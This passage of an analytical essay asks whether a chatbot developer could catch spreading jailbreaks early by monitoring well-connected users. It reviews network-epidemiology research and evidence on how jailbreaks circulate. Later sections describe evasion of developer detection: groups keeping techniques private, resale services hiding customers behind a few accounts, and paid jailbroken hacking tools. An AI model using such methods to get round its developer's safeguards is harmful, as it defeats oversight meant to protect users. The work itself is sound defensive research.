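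*Friendship Paradox Redux* contains the closest thing to evidence against premise 2. Hodas, Kooti and Lerman sorted Twitter users into four classes by how much they posted and, within each class, compared the third who received the most tweets with the third who received the fewest. In all four classes, the heavy receivers tended to get links that had already spread more widely. Among the least active users, the typical link cascade reaching heavy receivers had about 105 posts, against 13 for light receivers. Among the most active users, the gap was much smaller, at 203 to 145. The researchers conclude that overloaded users are poor detectors of small, developing cascades and seem to learn of something only when everyone around them already knows.

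Early warning concerns small cascades, so this result is a problem for the proposal. It isn't decisive, because the comparison holds activity fixed and sensors are more active than other people, so they may also read more of the larger volume they receive. In the hashtag study, sensors picked up hashtags earlier despite following many more accounts. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that the most connected people are automatically the best ones to watch, and the hashtag study can't remove that doubt because it selected hashtags that became large.

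### Samples that are too small or too large

Garcia-Herranz and colleagues found that a sample can be too small or too large to show a clear lead. A small sample contains few people who have used any given hashtag, so its average date of first use is mostly noise. In a very large sample, the sensor group starts to resemble the whole population, and the lead shrinks towards zero.

The second effect follows from a short calculation. Suppose the control group is a random share γ of the population, and the observer includes every contact of its members once as a sensor. Someone with k contacts becomes a sensor unless none of those contacts is drawn, so the chance of inclusion is 1 − (1 − γ)^k. With a control group of 1 per cent, this chance is about 10 per cent for a person with 10 contacts and 63 per cent for a person with 100. With a control group of 25 per cent, the chances are 94 per cent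 and almost 100 per cent, so nearly everybody is a sensor and popular people are hardly more likely to be included than others.

The researchers saw the same trade-off when they simulated infections in an artificial network of 50,000 people and took samples of 62 to 6,250. Larger samples gave shorter but more consistent leads. Moderately large samples gave the best chance of detecting a lead.

A chatbot developer's sample is much more likely to be too small than too large, since 10,000 out of 100 million users is 0.01 per cent. Garcia-Herranz and colleagues required at least ten users of a hashtag in a control sample before calculating a lead. A developer applying the same rule to 10,000 controls would have to wait until about 100,000 people had the technique.

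They also tested divergence alarms on the Twitter data. For the hashtag #openwebawards, the sensors were significantly ahead by day 13, 15 days before the estimated peak. They then tested simpler alarms that go off when the gap between the groups passes a fixed size. With the threshold at 0.25 per cent, they report relatively few alarms for hashtags that never became widely used. This is the best evidence that a divergence alarm can work on a large platform, but all of it comes from replaying recorded data. Popularity is also easier to detect than harm, because a hashtag alarm is correct if many people go on to use the hashtag, while a developer would also have to find out what the technique does.

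### Watching the accounts that people copy

The most recent of the four studies, by Angermaier and colleagues, has the shortest lead. X had stopped showing who followed whom, so they treated a retweet (one user reposting another's post) as the sign of a tie. They collected the tweets of 9,741 random users and listed the accounts those users had retweeted. They drew 10,000 of these accounts at random as sensors and obtained tweets from 9,121 of them for June to October 2024. For each web link that appeared in both groups, they compared when it first appeared in each.

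The sensors posted about 31 million tweets in those months and the random users about 5 million, so the activity problem was severe. Angermaier and colleagues dealt with it by downsampling. They chose a week at random, took all of the random group's links from that week, and randomly picked an equal number from the sensors' links that week. They did this 1,000 times. This removes the sensors' advantage from posting more, but it doesn't correct for other differences between the groups.

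Among links to news sites rated by NewsGuard, a company that scores the reliability of news outlets, the median lead was 70 minutes and the sensors were first in 66.9 per cent of comparisons. Among all links, most of which pointed to other tweets, the median lead was 36 minutes and the sensors were first in 59.9 per cent. The lead on news was unrelated to an outlet's reliability score. The sensors' head start was therefore no smaller for material from poor sources, which is useful to a developer, but appearing early among sensors does not indicate whether something is harmful.

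Some of the sensors' lead comes from how they were chosen. An account could become a sensor only if a random user had retweeted it. When a random user retweets a sensor's post containing a news link, the link appears in both groups, and the sensor must have posted it first. Every such pair adds to the sensors' lead, whether or not well-connected people generally get news sooner. The paper doesn't describe removing these pairs or running a shuffling test. Downsampling doesn't help, because it changes the number of posts but not their order.

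Copying probably doesn't explain the whole lead. Suppose sensors had no real advantage and came first in half of all the other pairs. For them to come first in 66.9 per cent overall, a random user would have to be copying a sensor in about a third of all pairs. That seems high, because the sensors were presumably a small sample of the accounts that the random users had retweeted. But more than half of the random group's tweets in the period were retweets, and copying would show up in exactly those links that appear in both groups. A clean test would be to drop every pair in which the random user was retweeting a sensor and measure how much of the 70-minute lead remained.

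A second difference between the groups biases the comparison in the same direction. When choosing the random users, Angermaier and colleagues excluded accounts with unusually high or low ratios of followers to accounts followed, partly to remove celebrities and media organisations. They describe no such filter for the sensors. A newspaper's account could therefore be a sensor, and a newspaper will usually post its story before its readers do. It would then be early because it was the source of the story, rather than because it heard the story early from its contacts.

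A developer that only wants early detection may not mind this, since people whose posts others copy are a sensible group to watch. But the developer would need to see who copies whom, and the study's 70 minutes would then be evidence for watching sources, with little bearing on premise 2.

### From days to minutes

Part of the drop across the four results comes from differences in what the researchers measured, so the results shouldn't be read as a trend of the method getting weaker. Angermaier and colleagues compared links within seven-day windows, so no lead in their study could be longer than a week, while some hashtags in the 2009 data had leads of 20 days. They also report a median lead, and their mean lead on rated news was nearly three times as long, at 199 minutes.

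How fast something spreads probably matters more. Flu takes days to pass from one person to the next, while a news link can be stale by the evening. If cases grow exponentially, a given exposure ratio (how many times more common the thing is among sensors than among controls) corresponds to a lead of a fixed number of doublings. The threefold ratio in the earlier example gives a lead of about 1.6 doublings, which is 13.9 days if cases double every nine days and 70 minutes if they double every 44 minutes. The sensors on X may therefore have had as large an advantage in doublings as the students at Harvard, but the studies give their leads in days, hours or minutes, so we can't tell.

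The platform had also changed. Twitter users in 2009 mostly saw posts from accounts they had chosen to follow. By 2024, an algorithm was selecting much of what X users saw, including posts from strangers, and a person's place in the follower network should matter less when links arrive from outside it. No study has varied the platform, what spreads and the measure one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributed.

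Even a short lead can be useful. Angermaier and colleagues cite a simulation of false claims spreading around the 2020 US election, in which removing a claim within 30 minutes cut its total spread by about 94 per cent, compared with 56 per cent when it was removed after four hours. But this benefit depends on someone being able to act at once, and a developer that still has to build a fix cannot.

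All four studies lack information that a developer would need. None ran a live alarm and counted how often it was wrong. All followed things that became common: an illness that the health service diagnosed in 8 per cent of students, hashtags with tens of thousands of uses, a hurricane, and links that turned up in two separate samples of fewer than 10,000 accounts. A technique used by 3,300 out of 100 million users would be rarer than almost anything they tracked.

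The social-media studies also had the ties, the spread and the records of both on one platform, which a chatbot developer probably would not have. The flu study is closer to the developer's situation, since the health service saw only the students who came in and nobody had recorded the contacts that passed on the flu. Simulations are also somewhat reassuring. *Limits of Friendship Networks in Predicting Epidemic Risk* (2015) compared epidemics spread through friendships with those spread through face-to-face encounters, choosing sensors by friendship in both cases. On average across the two, infection reached a tenth of the friend sensors 128 time units before it reached a tenth of the random ones. Lee and Jo describe a simulated epidemic among Singapore bus passengers in which contacts were also infected first.

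Jailbreaks also differ from flu and simulated infections in that people choose whether to try them. No study has measured how often or how soon well-connected people try the jailbreaks they receive.

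## Choosing whom to watch with and without a map of the network

Christakis and Fowler used contact sampling because mapping a whole social network is usually very difficult. An observer with a map, meaning a record of who is linked to whom, can use other methods that outperform contact sampling in most comparisons. Whether a developer should sample contacts therefore depends partly on how good its map is.

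### Choosing sensors with a full map

Leskovec, Krause and colleagues set out the standard method in *Cost-effective Outbreak Detection in Networks* (2007). They showed that one algorithm could choose both where to put a limited number of contamination sensors in a city's water pipes and which blogs to read to catch spreading stories early.

The observer first has to decide what makes a set of sensors good. *Outbreak detection for temporal contact data* (Sterchi, Sarasua and colleagues, 2021) applied the same approach to time-stamped contacts between people and considered three goals: a high chance of detecting an outbreak, a short time until detection, and a small number of people affected before detection. These goals can favour different sensors. For example, a user who hears of every jailbreak a month late raises the chance of detection but does little to limit how many people are affected.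 A developer probably cares most about the number affected, since that is closest to the harm it wants to prevent.

Extra sensors bring diminishing returns, whichever goal the observer picks. Only the first sensor reached in an outbreak matters, so a new sensor helps only in outbreaks that reach it before all the existing ones, and there are fewer of these as sensors are added. This property is called *submodularity*, which means that adding a sensor to a small set improves the score at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one.

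Suppose Bea and Cal are both linked to the same eight users, Dev is linked to four others, and there are no other links. A technique is equally likely to start with any of those twelve users, and the developer can watch two people to try to catch it within one step. Watching either Bea or Cal would catch the same eight cases, and watching Dev would catch the other four. Ranking people by degree selects Bea and Cal, which catches only eight of the twelve cases, while watching Bea and Dev would catch them all.

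The *greedy algorithm* finds this better pair. At each step it adds whichever sensor improves the score most, given the sensors already chosen. It takes Bea (or Cal, since they tie) and then Dev. It isn't always optimal, but with diminishing returns it always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible score. The argument for a set of k sensors is short:

1. At any stage, adding the whole of the best possible set would close the gap between the current score and the best score.
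2. Because of diminishing returns, the gains from adding the k members of that set one at a time to the current sensors sum to at least the gap.
3. At least one member would therefore close 1/k of the gap, and the greedy choice does at least as well.
4. After k choices, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the best score, which is always less than 1/e, or about 37 per cent.

The simple version of the algorithm recalculates every candidate's gain at every step. For 10,000 sensors and 100 million users, that would be about a trillion calculations. A candidate's gain never rises as the set grows, so the lazy version uses the old figure as an upper limit on the new one. After choosing Bea, it rechecks Cal, whose gain has dropped from eight to zero, and then Dev, whose gain is still four. None of the other twelve people ever had a gain above one, so it can choose Dev without rechecking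 them. Leskovec, Krause and colleagues found that their lazy algorithm was 700 times faster than the simple one.

Some people also cost more to watch than others, since a heavy user has more conversations to read. In lecture slides on the method, Leskovec (2009) shows that always choosing the best gain per unit of cost can fail badly. A nearly worthless sensor that costs almost nothing can have the best ratio, and buying it can leave too little money for the only valuable one. To avoid this, the greedy algorithm is run twice, once using gain per unit of cost and once ignoring costs, and the better result is kept. This guarantees at least half of the 63 per cent.

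The algorithm also needs outbreaks to score the candidates on. According to Leskovec's slides, the researchers simulated 3.6 million scenarios for a water network of 21,000 nodes and 25,000 pipes, which took 50 machines a month. For the blogs, they used real stories that had spread among about 45,000 blogs. The greedy selection did much better there than choosing blogs with many posts or links, but a selection tuned to past stories did less well on later ones. Restricting the choice to bigger blogs helped, presumably because a small blog can look valuable after being early on a few stories by luck.

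A developer could run the same algorithm on its records of past techniques, using only who typed each one and when, without knowing who is linked to whom. But it would need records of many techniques, and those records would leave out any technique it had never detected.

### Vaccinating acquaintances

Contact sampling began as a way to vaccinate people without a map of their network. *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations* (Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham, 2003) proposed drawing people at random and vaccinating one random acquaintance of each. The paper studied scale-free networks, in which most nodes have few links and a very few, the hubs, have enormous numbers. Random vaccination has to cover nearly everyone in such a network to stop an epidemic, because the hubs it misses keep the network connected. Vaccinating acquaintances stopped the epidemic after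 covering about a quarter of the population.

The procedure works because each contact a person has is another chance of being named. Suppose the observer makes half as many draws as there are people, and a person's contacts have five links each. The formula Cohen and colleagues used gives each contact about a 90 per cent chance of not naming that person. Someone with five contacts then has a 61 per cent chance of not being vaccinated, while someone with 50 has less than a 1 per cent chance. The procedure therefore finds almost every hub without measuring anyone's degree.

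A developer that made 10,000 draws from 100 million users would not get this result. Someone with 50 contacts would still be ten times as likely to enter the sensor group as someone with five, but their chance would be only about one in a thousand, so almost all the hubs would be left out. That matters less for watching than for vaccinating, because one hub in the group can raise an alarm, but vaccinating one hub won't stop an epidemic. The one-quarter figure is evidence about vaccination and does not show that a small sensor group will give early warning.

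Cohen and colleagues also suggested vaccinating only people whom at least two others had named, which lowers the fraction that needs vaccinating. With 10,000 draws, hardly anyone would be named twice. The developer could make 10 million draws and keep the 10,000 people named most often, but it would then have mapped much of the network.

Asking for a better-connected contact takes less work. *Improving immunization strategies* (2007) tested a version in which each person drawn names someone with more links than they have, or with more than a set number. This worked better than having them name an acquaintance at random, and it still needed no map. If people's degrees are unrelated to those of their contacts, contact sampling selects people in proportion to their degree, but an observer with a map that shows degrees can favour hubs more strongly. The same paper found that choosing people directly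 works better than acquaintance vaccination once the chance of being chosen rises faster than in proportion to degree.

Crawling the network is another option between having no map and having a full one. Lee and Jo describe a test by Maiya and Berger-Wolf on 12 social and technological networks. Their crawler started from one node and kept adding whichever neighbour had the most links to nodes already in the sample. In every network, it found high-degree nodes with a smaller sample than contact sampling needed. But those nodes might resemble Bea and Cal as sensors, because the crawler picks people who share contacts with the existing sample.

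### How much a map adds

Simulated vaccination campaigns give some idea of how much less effective contact sampling is than using a complete map. Lee and Jo summarise one by Manzo and van de Rijt, who built networks from a French survey of 2,029 people's close-range contacts and simulated vaccinating ten people a day. In loosely clustered networks, where a person's contacts seldom know one another, infections peaked at 437 without vaccination. The peak fell to 174 with random vaccination, 62 with vaccination of random acquaintances and 16 with vaccination of the best-connected people. Vaccinating acquaintances therefore achieved most of the reduction that vaccinating the best-connected people did.

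Vaccinating named contacts captured much less of the benefit of a map in simulations on 75 real village networks in India, also summarised by Lee and Jo. Random vaccination reduced total infections by 32.3 per cent, and vaccinating a named contact reduced them by only a further 10.7 per cent. Vaccinating the best-connected tenth of villagers cut infections by about two-thirds compared with random vaccination. The methods rank in the same order in both studies, but a developer can't use either study to work out how much it would lose without a map.

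*Efficient detection of contagious outbreaks in massive metropolitan encounter networks* (Sun, Axhausen and colleagues, 2014) measured early warning, which neither of the two studies above did. The researchers took a week of smart-card records from about 3 million bus passengers in Singapore and linked two people if they had been on the same bus at the same time. Passengers averaged 238.5 links, and their randomly chosen contacts averaged 442. The researchers then simulated epidemics that began with ten infected passengers and spread during shared journeys, with longer journeys carrying more risk.

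The contacts caught the simulated disease earlier than passengers in general, but the best-connected 0.01 per cent, about 270 people, gave longer and more reliable warnings. The best-connected group's lead shrank as the group grew, because it had to include less well-connected people. The contact group's lead stayed the same on average as the group grew, and varied less. In the hashtag study, however, larger contact samples had shorter leads. The results probably differ because Sun and colleagues counted a passenger again each time the sampling picked that passenger, so hubs kept their extra weight however large the sample became.

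In Singapore, watching the people who took the bus most often gave about as much warning as watching those with the most links. This weakens the case for a map, because counting trips doesn't require knowing who met whom. Frequent bus riders are bound to have more links, since every trip adds encounters. The same may be true of a chatbot whose heavy users share more conversations. If so, its developer would get most of the benefit of a map from usage logs.

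Sun and colleagues also found that a badly used map of the network can give less warning than contact sampling. They ranked passengers by *k-shell index*, which measures how deep in the network's densely connected core a person sits. To calculate it, one repeatedly removes the least connected people and records when each person is removed. For the fastest-spreading disease they tried, the top 1 per cent on this measure gave less warning than random contacts. They explain that people with a high index tend to be clustered together, as Bea and Cal are, while people with many links are spread more evenly.

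The study has two limits that matter here. The simulated disease spread along the same encounters the researchers had recorded, so their map of the network was perfect. They also measured lead time as the share of the population that had been infected rose from 5 to 25 per cent. For a chatbot with 100 million users, that period would start when 5 million had used a technique, and the developer would surely know about it by then.

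### When the best people to watch are not hubs

In *Observing network dynamics through sentinel nodes*, MacLaren, Barzel and Masuda (2024) searched for the few nodes that best reveal the average state of a whole network, such as the share of people infected once an epidemic has settled down. In a social network of 62 dolphins, four animals with one, six, seven and eight links were enough to track the average closely. In 100 runs on an artificial network of 1,000 nodes, the search never chose any of the largest hubs.

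A good set needed a mix of nodes with low and moderately high degrees, so that nodes above the average balanced nodes below it. Matching the mix was not enough, since the chosen sets did better than random sets with the same degrees 96.8 per cent of the time across 20 networks and four kinds of dynamics. The best single node was absent from the best sets of two, three and four nodes, which led MacLaren and colleagues to conclude that being a good sentinel is a property of the set rather than of its members.

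This doesn't contradict the Singapore result, because the goal is different. MacLaren and colleagues say that nodes which give early warning are unlikely to be representative, since the observer selects them for diverging from the rest. A developer has reason to want both early warning and a representative picture, and it can get the representative picture from its control group, which needs no map.

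### Tracing back from known cases

Once the developer has confirmed some users of a technique, it can start from them to choose whom to study next. Health workers call this contact tracing, and they usually trace forwards, to the people a patient may have infected. *The effectiveness of backward contact tracing in networks* (Kojaku, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2020) argues for also tracing backwards, to the person who infected the patient.

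Backward tracing is biased towards hubs even more strongly than contact sampling is. In a simple model, a person with k links is k times as likely to catch the disease early as a person with one link. That person can then infect up to k − 1 others, and a tracer can work back from any of them. The chance of reaching a person with k links is therefore proportional to k × (k − 1). Contact sampling is ten times as likely to find a user with 100 links as a user with ten, while backward tracing is 110 times as likely.

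Nobody usually knows who infected whom, so Kojaku and colleagues listed the contacts of every known case and picked the people who appeared on the most lists. In an artificial network of 250,000 people, these people had about as many links as the true sources of infection. In simulations on the recorded encounters of 567 university students, isolating known cases cut the epidemic's peak by about 15 per cent, and adding this kind of tracing cut it by about 50 per cent.

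Those reductions are probably too large. *Comparing the efficiency of forward and backward contact tracing* (2022) accepts that backward tracing leads to hubs but argues that the simulations systematically overestimate what tracing achieves, and that backward tracing is not superior to forward tracing in general. The original simulations assumed that isolating one person prevents every later infection in that person's chain, but in a real network some of those people would catch the disease from somebody else.

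The field evidence is more modest but still favourable. *Empirical evidence on the efficiency of backward contact tracing in COVID-19* reports on a programme that looked back seven days from a patient's symptoms or test, instead of the usual two, and found 42 per cent more cases. But tracers found the extra patients an average of 1.8 days further into their infectious period, so there was less transmission left to prevent.

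Backward tracing can't give a developer its first warning of a technique, because it needs cases to start from, but it could help choose sensors for the next technique. Users who appeared among the contacts of confirmed cases for several different techniques would be better candidates than random contacts, if the visible links are related to how techniques spread. They would have been picked out by their connection to jailbreaks as well as by their popularity. However, if a new technique starts in a different community, these users may be the last to hear of it.

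### Incomplete and misleading maps

These comparisons support using contact sampling as a substitute for a map of the network, though a good map works better. It is harder to determine how bad a map must be before contact sampling works better.

*Immunization strategies in networks with missing data* (Rosenblatt, Smith and colleagues, 2020) tested this by deleting people at random from simulated networks of 1,000, using the incomplete network to decide whom to vaccinate, and then running epidemics through the complete one. Most of the networks were modelled on one of people at risk of HIV in Colorado Springs. With few people missing, vaccinating those with the highest degree or betweenness worked best. The point at which some acquaintance methods overtook them ranged from 40 to 80 per cent of people missing, depending on how many could be vaccinated. Random vaccination did worst in every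 condition, so the incomplete map was still useful with 80 per cent of people missing.

The map lost its value fastest when the campaign was large. When the campaign vaccinated 15 per cent of the population by degree, the average outbreak grew from 11 per cent of people when the map was complete to 42 per cent when 80 per cent of people were missing from it. With only 5 per cent vaccinated, the outbreak grew from about 43 to 50 per cent. This is partly because the larger campaign had to vaccinate 150 people when only 200 of the 1,000 were visible, which left little room to be selective. A developer picking 10,000 sensors from 20 million visible users would not have that problem. If the gaps in its map are random, the map may remain the better guide even when most users are missing from it.

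The acquaintance methods that did best with many people missing all let the people drawn name contacts who were absent from the incomplete network. One version added each newly named person to the list for later draws, and it performed slightly better as more data went missing, because the people it discovered tended to be well connected. A developer would lack this advantage because it looks up contacts in its own records instead of asking users to name them, so it can't follow ties missing from those records. The fairest comparison for a developer is the version in which both methods used the same incomplete data, and Rosenblatt and colleagues do not list that version among those that became the best choice. The crossover at 40 to 80 per cent may therefore not apply to a developer.

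The gaps may not be random, either, because people who trade jailbreaks have reasons to hide their ties from developers. Even a complete map can show the wrong kind of tie. *Predicting and containing epidemic risk using on-line friendship networks* found that friendships predicted who would be infected far less accurately than actual encounters did. Lee and Jo describe a simulation with about 169,000 users of the review site Yelp, in which a disease spread between people who reviewed the same business on the same day. Vaccinating people whom random users would later encounter worked better than vaccinating those users' friends, which still worked better than vaccinating random users.

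A rough map of a network can work well for choosing whom to watch if it records the right kind of tie. *A practical method to target individuals for outbreak detection and control* (Chowell and Viboud, 2013) discusses a method that used readily available information about which high-school pupils spend time in the same places. In simulated flu outbreaks, it compared favourably with methods that needed detailed contact records, though nobody had yet tried it on real flu.

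A misleading map can harm degree ranking more than contact sampling. In a graph built from company subscriptions, contact sampling does no better than random sampling, but degree ranking could put all 10,000 sensors in a single firm. A developer that doubts its map therefore has some reason to prefer contact sampling, because a wrong map is more likely to remove its advantage over random sampling than to make it perform worse.

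A developer that trusts its map of the network has little reason to sample contacts. If it already stores everyone's contacts, it can count each user's links in one pass through the data and choose the sensors directly. Contact sampling would help only if the links were scattered across systems the developer could not easily combine, or if it had decided to protect privacy by opening 10,000 contact lists instead of 100 million.

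## Whether jailbreaks spread from person to person

Premise 3 is that jailbreaks spread by contagion, along links the developer can see. Whether the developer can see those links depends on its records. But current evidence suggests that many people get jailbreaks from a public post, a large chat group or a paid service rather than from someone they know.

### How a broadcast removes the head start

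Suppose someone posts a working jailbreak on a public website, and one in every 10,000 users of a chatbot reads and tries it that day. If reading the site is unrelated to how many contacts a user has, the rate is the same among users with three contacts as among users with 300. Cases then appear in both groups at the same rate on the same day, even though people in the sensor group are better connected, so the exposure ratio is one and the lead time is zero.

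A technique may also spread privately for a while before someone posts it, and sensors can help during that phase. Take the earlier developer with 100 million users and 10,000 sensors, where sensors are three times as likely as other users to have a technique early on. Suppose 500 people have got the technique from friends when somebody posts it, and 50,000 more try it that day. Before the post, the sensor group had a 14 per cent chance of containing at least one case, compared with 5 per cent for a control group of the same size, so the sensors would probably have given no warning. After the post, each group should contain at least five cases. A sample of this size is likely to help only if a technique reaches several thousand people privately, but with 100,000 sensors, several hundred people would be enough.

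### The first year of public sharing

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed record of how jailbreaks travelled, but it is now three years old. It covers 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people shared between December 2022 and December 2023. Most came from Reddit, prompt-sharing websites and six servers on Discord, a chat platform whose servers people join by invitation. Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 78.7 per cent did so only once.

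That figure is compatible with either kind of spread. One post on a large forum can reach thousands of people, and the data would not include someone who learned a jailbreak from a friend and told two others privately. The persistent accounts look more like broadcasters. Shen and colleagues found 28 accounts that kept sharing for more than 100 days, averaging nine jailbreaks each. The busiest posted 36 on three Discord servers over 250 days.

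The researchers also grouped the prompts by similarity of wording into 131 families, which correspond roughly to techniques. About nine in ten families were small, typically involving two accounts and two sources over 42 days. The 11 largest averaged 24 accounts and seven sources over 208 days. So most techniques barely spread, at least in public, while a few attracted many people who reworded and reposted them for months. Shen and colleagues suggest that people passed on the techniques that worked. This pattern is some evidence that jailbreaks spread from person to person among enthusiasts, though the data don't show who got a technique from whom.

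Jailbreak families usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. This combines the two processes, since a few people presumably carried each technique between communities and everyone in a community could then read it. The people who hear early are then those who belong to several communities, which may have little to do with how many links they have in a developer's user graph. Carrying techniques between communities also became less important during the year. From September 2023, websites supplied more than three-quarters of the jailbreaks, and two of the large families appeared on only one site.

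One family fits the proposal much better. It took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to get to Reddit. Comments on Discord suggest that this was because the people sharing it had asked one another to keep it off public platforms to avoid detection. Contact sampling needs a long private phase like this one. However, everybody in a Discord channel can read a post there, so the technique may have spread through a series of small broadcasts rather than from person to person. This is also only one family out of 131.

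All these figures count posts, which are not uses. A post may lead to no uses or to 100,000, and a person may use a technique for weeks before posting it. The 23-day gap therefore can't be read as a lead time among users. Collecting posts also favours broadcasts, because a recipe sent in a private message leaves nothing for researchers to collect. (*JailbreaksOverTime* faced the same lack of data on use, and its dataset relies partly on website votes as a stand-in.)

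### Wide cascades and deep ones

Research on other online material suggests what the missing data might look like. In *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (2016), Goel, Anderson and colleagues studied about a billion cascades on Twitter, in which people passed on news stories, videos, images and petitions. They measured each cascade's *structural virality*, the average number of steps between two people in it along the links through which it spread. In a cascade of 100 people, the average is just under two steps if one person passes something directly to the other 99, and about 34 if they pass it along in a chain.

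"The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion" found cascades of almost every shape, but structural virality was typically low, even in large cascades. These grew large mainly because one account with a big audience had shared the item. If jailbreaks spread in the same way, most users of a widely used technique will have learned it from its biggest broadcast.

A "broadcast" on Twitter still travels along links, so this weakens the proposal less than it seems to. An account that follows 500 others is more likely to follow the source than an account that follows five. Goel and colleagues reproduced the pattern with a simple model of contagion in which each contact had a low chance of passing the item on and a few people had enormous numbers of links. Well-connected followers can therefore see an item early even in a very shallow cascade. But a chatbot developer would have to see the follow links,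 or other links that correlate with them, and neither would help with a post that people find through a search engine.

### Where jailbreaks circulate now

The public forums have changed since 2023. Reddit's main jailbreaking community had about 13,500 accounts when Shen and colleagues collected their data. According to PiunikaWeb (2025), it had over 229,000 when Reddit closed it in December 2025, and its members were moving to Discord. X announced terms that would forbid jailbreaking from January 2026.

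If closures push people into smaller groups, techniques should take longer to become public, which would favour contact sampling. But the closures haven't ended public posting. The disputed announcement of a Fable 5 jailbreak appeared on X months after the new terms took effect. *Flash Report*, the security company ZeroFox's account of criminal forums in June 2026, describes another person who claimed to have got past Fable 5's restrictions within a day of its release and posted a complete jailbreak file on a dark-web forum. If the file worked, that technique stayed private for almost no time.

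IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* cites a researcher at the threat-intelligence firm Open Measures, who says people discover jailbreaks on 4chan, develop them together on Discord, sell them on Telegram and promote them on X. Discord looks like the most promising place for sensors, since a small group there may have a technique for some time before anybody advertises it.

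Contact sampling may be less useful for finding small groups. Pixel Envy's *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok* quotes Emanuel Maiberg of 404 Media, who has followed one Telegram group for a couple of years while its members found ways around image generators' guardrails. If the members of such a group are linked only to one another, like the 51 hobbyists in the earlier example, contact sampling has no advantage in finding them. It would do better if members also had friends outside the group with few links of their own.

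People also share links to what a model has produced. Pixel Envy quotes *WIRED* on a cache of about 1,200 links to images and videos made with Grok, and on other links that *WIRED* found in Google's index or on a forum. A link to a conversation can pass on the prompts as well as the output, whether the user sends it privately to a friend or posts it publicly.

Paid services are harder to fit into the proposal, because the customer doesn't need to learn the technique. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a seller who posted a jailbreak tutorial on a Russian-language forum on 31 March 2026. By 21 June the same person was offering a hacking tool with jailbreaks built in, with free access for the first 50 testers. The tutorial was broadcast to the forum rather than passed from person to person, and the tool's customers can benefit from a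 jailbreak without typing one.

Todd, in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, describes Kriminal, a subscription chatbot that researchers traced to xAI's Grok. Kriminal claims more than 2,300 active users, an unverified figure. If the service sends all their requests through a few accounts of its own, xAI would see only those accounts, and the customers' friendships would be irrelevant. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude*, reports a similar subscription called Luciferus. Nobody has published an estimate of how much misuse now goes through such services, but a sensor group can't detect the misuse that does.

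Other users may find a jailbreak for themselves, and how many do so probably depends on how hard it is. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, said that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. People have more reason to ask a friend for a jailbreak when finding one takes seven hours than when it takes ten minutes. As models become harder to jailbreak, a larger share of the people who use jailbreaks should therefore get them from others, whether by contagion, by broadcast or by paying.

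Automation could reverse this. A program that searches for jailbreaks unattended spares people those seven hours of work, and two unconnected people running similar programs may find the same technique in the same week. *JailbreaksOverTime* left automated attacks out of its 2025 dataset on the grounds that they were less common, were expensive and required expertise. AI agents have improved a great deal since then, so that judgement may be out of date. Defences have improved too. The think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) notes that testers had spent over 1,700 hours on one of Anthropic's defences by January 2026 without finding a universal jailbreak, and that the UK institute developed a more powerful attack method the following month.

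### Copying an attack that worked

The best direct evidence of copying comes from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players used a language model to guard an imaginary bank account and tried to trick the models guarding other players' accounts. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 563,349 attack records from the game. The attacks were prompt injections, which are texts that get a model to set aside its instructions. They are closely related to jailbreaks but not identical. Each player could read the full text of every attack on their own account, so attackers could not hide their wording from their victims.

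Chen and colleagues compared each attack a player received with up to five others that were circulating among similar players at the same time but never reached that player. Within a week, players had used against somebody else 10.0 per cent of the attacks that had beaten them, 0.72 per cent of the received attacks that had failed, and 0.03 per cent of those they had not received. Because the comparison is between attacks for the same player at the same moment, differences in how active players are can't explain the result.

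Most of the reuse probably came from reading the attack itself. If players had instead picked up attacks from a forum they shared with the attacker, they should also have used the attacker's other texts, including ones sent only to other people, but they almost never did.

But copying explains only part of the successful attacking in the game. Chen and colleagues sorted successful attacks by whether the attacker had received the text before first using it:

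| Where the attacker's text came from | Share of successful attacks |
|---|---|
| The attacker had received the same text | 23.2% |
| The attacker had received a reworded version | 14.8% |
| The attacker was the first known user | 48.1% |
| Others had used it, but the attacker had not received it | 13.8% |

At most about 38 per cent of successes therefore followed this route from person to person. The chains were also short. In 82 per cent of cases where a player received a text before using it, the sender had not received it from anyone in the game, and the longest chain included seven players.

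The game also made transmission unusually easy. It delivered each attack to the victim automatically and rewarded players for attacking, whereas a chatbot user has to decide to send a jailbreak to a friend, who has to decide to try it. So the study is good evidence that people copy a working attack once they have it, but it provides little evidence about how often they would choose to pass one on.

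Successful attacks were also reused quickly, with 81 per cent of the reuse over two weeks happening within a day. If the number of chatbot users who had a technique doubled every day, a threefold exposure ratio would give sensors a lead of only about a day and a half. Among players who had attacked nobody in the previous week, a successful attack was only 0.4 percentage points more likely to be reused than a failed one, compared with 17.4 points among those who had made at least 50 attacks. A well-connected chatbot user with no interest in jailbreaks may resemble the inactive players and receive a technique early without ever typing it into the model.

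### One contact or several

A person can catch flu from a single contact, but people sometimes adopt a behaviour only after several of their contacts have. Centola and Macy call these simple and complex contagion in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (2007). Complex contagion can remove the hubs' head start, depending on what people wait for before they adopt the behaviour.

Suppose 1 per cent of users, scattered at random through the network, have tried a technique. For each of three rules, the table shows the chance that enough of a person's contacts have tried it to persuade that person.

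| The person tries it after | 10 contacts | 100 contacts |
|---|---|---|
| One contact has | 10% | 63% |
| Two contacts have | 0.4% | 26% |
| A fifth of their contacts have | 0.4% | almost zero |

If everyone waits until two of their contacts have used a jailbreak, hubs adopt it even further ahead of other people than under simple contagion, because they have more contacts who might use it. Hubs adopt last if everyone waits for a fifth of their contacts instead, since someone with 100 contacts needs 20 of them to go first, and most of the others will not have heard of the technique yet.

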